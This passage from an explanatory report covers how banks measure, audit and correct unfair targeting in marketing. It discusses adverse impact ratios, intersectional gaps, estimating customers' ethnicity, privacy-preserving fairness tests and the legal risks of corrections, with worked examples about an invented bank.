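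Because of this conflict, a bank has to decide which errors matter most. An unwanted letter about a cheap card does its recipient very little harm, so equal opportunity is a reasonable priority for that product. For a high-cost loan, the bank should worry more about contacting people whom the loan would harm.

The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates. If the rates were 11% and 10%, the last row of the table would read 7.4% and 6.7%. A bank also shouldn't assume that its observed base rates are accurate, since an uneven earlier campaign created the apparent gap between David and Elena. It should check them by contacting a random sample of customers before attributing unequal results to the mathematics.

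### Further problems in marketing

**Offers compete for space.** A customer who sees a mortgage offer in the app may not be shown a card offer. If group B sees fewer card offers because it sees more offers for a better product, the ratio for the card alone would be misleading. One solution is to add up the estimated value of all the offers each group receives.

If a card offer is worth €10 to the average recipient and a loan offer costs the average recipient €8, the invented bank's offers are worth an average of €0.73 to each customer in group A and cost each customer in group B an average of €0.50. These averages depend heavily on the estimated values. McCalman notes that most standard measures treat every harm as equally large, although cancelling a credit card may be a nuisance to a wealthy person and devastating to someone short of money.

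The ratio also depends on the period over which offers are counted. If the bank made a new random selection of card recipients each month, at rates of 11.25% for group A and 5% for group B, about 76% of group A and 46% of group B would receive at least one offer within a year. The ratio would rise from 0.44 to 0.60. If the model picked the same people every month, it would stay at 0.44.

The bank can't calculate equal opportunity directly because it doesn't know which of the people it never contacted would have taken the card. Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, propose estimating this with the uplift model itself. After the campaign, they compare what each contacted customer did with the model's prediction of what that person would have done without contact. For everyone else, they compare what the person did with the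 model's prediction of what they would have done if contacted. They then rank customers again and treat those at the top as the people the company should have contacted.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský tried this on public data about 17,000 Starbucks customers. In one campaign, the model selected women 1.86 times as often as men. But the measures that used the estimated outcomes all fell within a tolerance of 0.2 either side of equality, which the researchers said increased confidence in the model's decisions.

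That reassurance is weak because a flawed model would also produce flawed estimates. David and Elena's bank would have concluded that it was right not to write to Elena, since its model still predicted that she wouldn't respond. Kadıoğlu and Michalský acknowledge that their method assumes a good model, and in nine of their ten campaigns, following the model earned less than sending no offers.

The tolerance is also too wide for a campaign that contacted only the top 10% of customers. If half of a company's customers are women and it contacts 10% of its customers, all of them women, the selection rates are 20% for women and 0% for men. The difference of 0.2 would still fall within the tolerance.

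**Small groups can hide a gap.** A bank that checks sex and ethnicity separately can miss unequal treatment of people defined by both. Suppose half of each ethnic group are women, and the bank sends card offers at these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.5% | 16% | 10% |
| Women | 11.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both single-trait ratios are 1, but women in group B receive offers at a quarter of the rate of men in the same group.

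Checking every combination of traits can produce false alarms because some groups will be tiny. Suppose a bank treats everyone equally and sends offers to 10% of customers. In a group of 200 people, the selection rate will fall below 8%, and so fail the four-fifths rule, about one time in seven by chance. A bank that checks 20 such groups should expect about three false alarms. For small numbers, the EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at results over a longer period. A bank can combine a year of monthly campaigns, but it may then take a year to discover a real problem.

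## How is a bank's targeting audited and corrected?

A bank with a low adverse impact ratio knows that two groups receive offers at different rates, but not why. To find the cause and decide what to change, it has to audit the whole path from customer records to offers. The invented bank, which offered its low-rate card to 11.25% of group A and 5% of group B, could do this in seven steps.

### An audit in seven steps

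1. **List the decisions.** The bank writes down every rule, model and person that affects who hears about the card, including the credit criteria, the propensity model, the ranking formula and the opt-out list. Models from outside suppliers belong on the list too. Mastercard evaluates the AI systems it buys as well as those it builds, according to the Alan Turing Institute.

2. **Log every customer.** For each campaign, the bank records who was eligible, how the models scored them and what it offered them. The log must include customers who received nothing, because no selection rate can be calculated without them.

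3. **Attach group membership.** The bank adds each customer's sex, age and ethnicity, as far as it knows or can estimate them. It keeps these in a separate file that the marketing models can't read.

4. **Compute the measures.** The bank should choose its measures before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to report the most flattering one. It can't take them from a standard list. France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), argues in a discussion paper that such choices depend on the context, the available data and the system's objectives.

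5. **Trace the gap.** The bank works out which decisions and inputs produce it.

6. **Search for alternatives.** The bank looks for a model or rule that sells about as many cards with a smaller gap.

7. **Monitor.** The bank repeats the measurements for each campaign, because its customers, products and models change.

If a model has no data on ethnicity, an auditor has to examine its inputs to trace a gap in scores between ethnic groups. Testing whether ethnicity still affects the scores after adjusting for all of the inputs will find nothing, because the inputs alone determine the score.

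This is easiest if the model multiplies each input by a weight w and adds up the results. The gap in average scores then splits exactly:

gap = Σⱼ wⱼ × (average of input j in group A − average of input j in group B)

The invented bank's average scores are 50 in group A and 41.4 in group B. Suppose the gap splits like this:

| Input | Points of the gap |
|---|---|
| Responses to earlier card offers | 4.1 |
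| Credit limit | 2.4 |
| Years as a customer | 1.2 |
| All other inputs | 0.9 |
| Total | 8.6 |

Earlier responses account for 4.1 points, almost half of the gap. The bank may find that it counted people it never contacted as uninterested, as David and Elena's bank did. If the corrected records show no difference in interest, those 4.1 points disappear. If the bank still wrote to 11.25% of group A, it would then write to about 7.5% of group B, and the ratio would rise from 0.44 to 0.67.

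With models like PRAGMA, the gap between groups can't be divided so neatly among the inputs. The bank can instead hide one kind of event, such as visits to the loan page, from every customer's history, recompute the scores and see how much the gap shrinks. Because different events carry overlapping information, the separate effects won't add up to the whole gap.

### The Veritas project in Singapore

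In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance. It then convened Veritas, a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI companies, to turn the principles into a procedure. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021) divides the fairness assessment into five parts. The bank first explains what the system is for and where it is used. It then checks the data and models for unintended bias and measures whether any group is disadvantaged. Finally, it justifies using any personal attributes and reviews how it monitors the system.

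The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges the answers. The bank must also state what fairness means for that system. McCalman, whose institute helped design the method, argues that no single measure of fairness suits every system. A bank could set itself an easy target, so McCalman proposes sharing parts of the assessment with customers, ethics panels and regulators, who can then challenge the target as well as the result.

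HSBC (2021) led the work on customer marketing, which included a simulated campaign for unsecured personal loans. The team held that if a marketing system leads someone to take a product they would not otherwise have had, it shares responsibility for the product's harms and benefits. The team therefore looked at defaults as well as who received an offer.

The simulation described in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021) focused particularly on foreign nationals. Banks had approved fewer of their loan applications in the past, so a model trained on those records could disadvantage them further. One remedy was to change their score threshold. The study also found that excluding nationality from the data would lead to more rejections of foreign nationals, which was used to justify including it. HSBC proposed checking the data before a campaign,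 monitoring the output during the campaign and having senior managers review the results.

The case shows how an audit can work, but not how real campaigns treat foreign nationals. Veritas published only cases that used synthetic or open data, because a full assessment would reveal a bank's objectives, performance and customer profiles. Banks in the team assessed similar real systems internally. The method is also voluntary. MAS has continued the project, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023) reports that the consortium behind the latest open-source software had 31 members.

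### Estimating a customer's group

Many banks don't know their customers' ethnicity. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex in connection with credit. The main exception is for home loans, where lenders must collect some of these data. A lender may also ask as part of a formal self-test, if it tells people they need not answer. In the EU, ethnic origin is special category data, but sex and age are not, so a bank can usually test for gaps by sex and age with its own records.

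When they lack data on customers' race, American lenders and researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers introduced in 2008. It combines US census data on how common each race is among people with a given surname and where people of each race live.

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a race, s a surname and g a small area, and the sum runs over all races r′. Suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 70% are white, and her area is home to 0.01% of the country's Black population and 0.001% of its white population. The probability that she is Black is

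0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 0.81

Adding the address raises the estimate from 30%, based on the surname alone, to 81%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

An analyst can label customers as Black if their estimated probability of being Black is above a cut-off, such as 80%. Alternatively, the analyst can use the probabilities as weights, so that a customer with an 81% probability of being Black and a 19% probability of being white counts as 0.81 of a Black customer and 0.19 of a white one. European banks can't simply copy this method of estimating race, because it relies on US census data. An estimate of someone's ethnic origin may also be special category data under EU law.

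### How labelling errors distort an audit

Suppose the invented bank estimates its customers' groups, and 20% of those it labels B really belong to A, while 10% of those it labels A really belong to B. If the errors have nothing to do with who receives an offer, the bank will measure these rates:

- labelled A: 0.9 × 11.25% + 0.1 × 5% = 10.6%
- labelled B: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 11.25% = 6.25%

The ratio reads 0.59 instead of 0.44. Mixing the groups makes them look more alike, so the bank underestimates the problem. If it knows the error rates, it can undo the effect:

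true gap = measured gap / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1)

The measured gap is about 4.4 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.7 gives the true gap of 6.25.

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) showed that errors in estimated race can hide uneven delivery in paired-ad audits of advertising platforms, particularly when the sample is small or the unevenness is slight. Platforms report only totals, so an auditor can't correct each person's label. The researchers instead modelled how errors in the target audience carry over to the people who see the ad. They tested this correction on simulated ads because they couldn't vary the true unevenness of real ones, and it detected unevenness that the uncorrected analysis missed.

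Errors in labelling customers' groups can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of the bank's group B live in neighbourhoods where almost everyone belongs to group B, and 3% of them receive the card offer. The other half live in mixed neighbourhoods, and 7% of them receive it. The average is still 5%. If the method recognises only customers in the segregated neighbourhoods as B and labels everyone else A, the measured rates are 3% for B and 10.8% for A, and the ratio falls to 0.28. The gap is exaggerated because the method recognises only the half of group B that receives fewer offers.

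*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) breaks down these errors mathematically. Assigning people to groups by a probability cut-off can overstate or understate a gap, depending on how the outcome varies with location and other proxies. On mortgage data, this method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off. Using the probabilities as weights tended to understate it. For instance, in a neighbourhood where everyone has a 50% probability of belonging to each group, weighting gives both groups the same offer rate, even if every offer went to group A.

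*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxies for a protected characteristic generally cannot determine the true gap between groups on their own. For example, if a bank sends 10 offers to a neighbourhood with 50 customers from each of two groups, the totals are consistent with all 10 going to either group. An honest audit would therefore report a range. The direction of a gap may be more reliable than its size. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which estimates of race overstated some disparities and understated others, but could still help to show which group was worse off.

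Where the law allows it, the bank can rely less on estimates by asking a sample of customers which group they belong to. If 1,000 customers from each group answered, a gap of 11.25% against 5% would be statistically clear, with a z of about 5. The main weakness is that people who answer may differ from people who don't.

### Testing fairness without exposing customers

A bank has to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity to check whether it treats ethnic groups fairly, and the resulting file could leak or end up in a marketing model. The EU's AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it.

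Developers of high-risk systems may use such data only when strictly necessary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for correcting the bias. Developers must also restrict reuse, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that all of these safeguards must be met. The exception now also covers developers and users of other AI systems, so a bank could rely on it to test a propensity model that isn't high-risk, though the bank would still need an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. The exception may not cover simple selection rules written by staff, like those Intesa used for Isybank, because these may not count as AI.

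Disability campaigners objected to the change. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that lawmakers should have placed stronger duties on developers, and that making sensitive data easier to process is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities supported the reform's aim but warned that it must not weaken fundamental rights. The danger is real, but a bank with no data on disability can't discover that its app never shows disabled customers a good offer. Banks can reduce the risk and still check for this by using small samples, keeping the data only briefly and storing it separately.

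A trusted third party can keep the sensitive data away from the bank. For example, an independent body could hold customers' answers about ethnicity, receive the bank's list of coded offers and return only totals for each group. This moves the risk to the third party, which must protect the answers and must not learn customers' names. The AI Act's exception, as enacted in 2024, barred other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so a bank planning to rely on it would first need to establish whether it allows this arrangement.

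Encryption can remove the need to trust any single organisation with customers' answers. Suppose Ana belongs to group B, which her app codes as 1, with 0 for everyone else. The app splits the 1 into two random-looking numbers, 734,512 and 265,489, which add up to 1 once the leading million is dropped. The bank receives one number and the independent body the other, and neither can work out Ana's group from its number alone. Each organisation adds up its numbers for everyone who received the card, and the two totals, combined in the same way, give the number of recipients in group B. The method fails to keep customers' groups private if the two organisations secretly pool their data.

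Chen and colleagues used proxies partly because no secure method of this kind was available for fairness checks at the time. Apple has instead analysed demographic data on users' devices without collecting them centrally, and Meta and LinkedIn have asked users to provide such data voluntarily, according to Imana and colleagues.

Even totals can expose someone in a tiny group if they are exact, so a bank might use differential privacy to add random noise to them. The invented bank made 1,000 card offers to group B, so the typical error of 14 customers at an ε of 0.1 would change the ratio by less than 0.01. The same noise would make an audit of a very small group useless.

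### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction is to fix faulty data, such as the missing record of who received letters. Dropping an input is also simple but often works poorly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed sensitive data and closely correlated inputs from a public dataset. Every model became less accurate, and some discrimination remained through less obvious proxies. A bank can sometimes do better by changing an input, such as by replacing the credit limit with the share of the limit in use.

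Constrained training builds the correction into the model. The model minimises

prediction error + λ × |average score in A − average score in B|

A larger λ shrinks the gap more but also lowers accuracy more. Such methods don't always work, and the constrained model in the 2023 study did not consistently improve fairness. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) applies correction during training to uplift models, with promising results on real data.

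A bank that tries several corrections can then look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. Suppose the invented bank tests these versions on customers it left out of the training data:

| Version | Expected profit | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | €500,000 | 0.44 |
| Corrected response records | €530,000 | 0.67 |
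| Corrected records, without credit limit | €527,000 | 0.74 |
| Corrected records, constrained training | €522,000 | 0.81 |
| Corrected records, separate cut-offs for A and B | €505,000 | 1.00 |

Correcting the records is better on both counts, so the bank has no reason to keep its current model. It then has to decide how much profit to give up. Constrained training reduces profit by €8,000, or 1.5%. Whether the model still serves the same purpose after that loss is a matter of judgement, because US law has never set an acceptable loss.

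Searching by trial and error also leaves doubt about whether a better model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method for simple linear models that either finds an alternative that has a smaller gap between groups and still performs as well as required, or proves that none exists. The proof covers only models of that type built on the same inputs, so a lender could still do better with new data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas later argued that a purely numerical definition of a better model is not enough, partly because a model that looks better on past data may not be better on new customers.

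Evidence on the cost of correcting for fairness comes mainly from lending. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* found that setting fairness goals gave applicants from low- and moderate-income areas more equal access to credit, but also led to more defaults, which hurt borrowers and lenders. Combining the goals with a better model could raise both fairness and profit.

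Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* describes a study in which the approach that focused most on fairness removed nearly all of the differences in model performance between groups and produced the highest profit. It did so by finding good borrowers whom lenders had rejected because of incomplete histories. Equalising how well the model works for each group doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. These results also don't show what a correction would cost in marketing, where a mistaken contact usually costs far less than a default.

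For targeting itself, Ascarza and Israeli's bias-eliminating adapted trees (BEAT) change how an uplift model divides customers. An ordinary uplift tree splits customers by questions such as "is the credit limit above €3,000?" and prefers those that separate people who respond strongly to contact from people who don't. BEAT subtracts a penalty if a question also separates protected groups:

value of a split = difference in uplift − γ × difference in protected characteristics

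With a large γ, the model relies on questions that leave the groups balanced. The bank needs group data to train the model but not to score customers. However, the model ignores some useful differences between customers because they coincide with sex or ethnicity. In a student thesis, Haanappel found that BEAT did not perform significantly better than a model trained without the protected variables, so its advantage may depend on the data.

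None of these methods can learn about customers whom the bank never contacts. Random exploration can, if the bank gives every eligible customer at least, say, a 5% chance of receiving the offer and records each person's probability p. It can then estimate a group's true response rate:

response rate = Σ(y / p) / Σ(1 / p)

The sums cover the people the bank contacted, and y is 1 for those who took the card. Someone who had a 5% chance of being contacted counts 20 times, to represent similar people who were not contacted. Exploring wastes some letters or app space, and the few customers with large weights make the estimate noisy. A bank should explore only with offers it would be happy for any eligible customer to accept, which rules out high-cost loans.

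Exploitative offers sometimes call for a blunter correction, such as a ban on marketing credit in response to a missed payment, a run of betting deposits, an abandoned loan application or similar triggers. The bank has to apply the ban as a final check after the ranking, because a model that isn't given the trigger may still infer it from other data. The ban also has to cover every channel, as the case of David Harris shows. A standard from the American non-profit Consumer Reports goes further and allows push marketing and unsolicited digital offers only with express consent. However, a ban could stop the bank from offering Ana an 8% loan to replace her 35% overdraft, unless it exempts offers that reduce a customer's total interest.

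### Can a correction itself be discrimination?

Separate cut-offs close the invented bank's gap completely, but they treat customers with the same score differently because of their ethnicity. In the United States, that is disparate treatment, and a good motive is generally not a defence. Adding race to a lending model's inputs has the same problem, even if it makes the model more accurate for minority customers.

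The harder case is a bank that uses group data only to test its models and then picks the one with the smaller gap between groups. Every customer faces the same rule, but the bank chose it partly because of its effect on a racial group. Critics can point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. Defenders reply that the firefighters had already taken the exam, and that the Court did not object to employers considering beforehand how to design a fair test. Choosing a marketing model before a campaign looks more like designing the test, since customers have not done anything to earn a place on the mailing list.

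The 2026 version of Regulation B makes this choice riskier, because it forbids lenders from adopting neutral criteria as proxies in order to help or harm a protected group. A lender that documents a better model, with fewer errors for a group it had misjudged, is in a much stronger position than one that adjusts scores until the numbers match. The rule also means that, outside housing, federal law no longer gives American lenders much reason to search for alternatives. *The Fair Lending Model* argues that the design of regulation strongly influences how companies test for discrimination.

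European law is more permissive. EU equality directives let member states permit measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex or ethnic origin, and Britain's Equality Act allows proportionate positive action. A bank would still have to show that its measure addresses a real disadvantage, so it would still do well to correct its data before changing anyone's cut-off.
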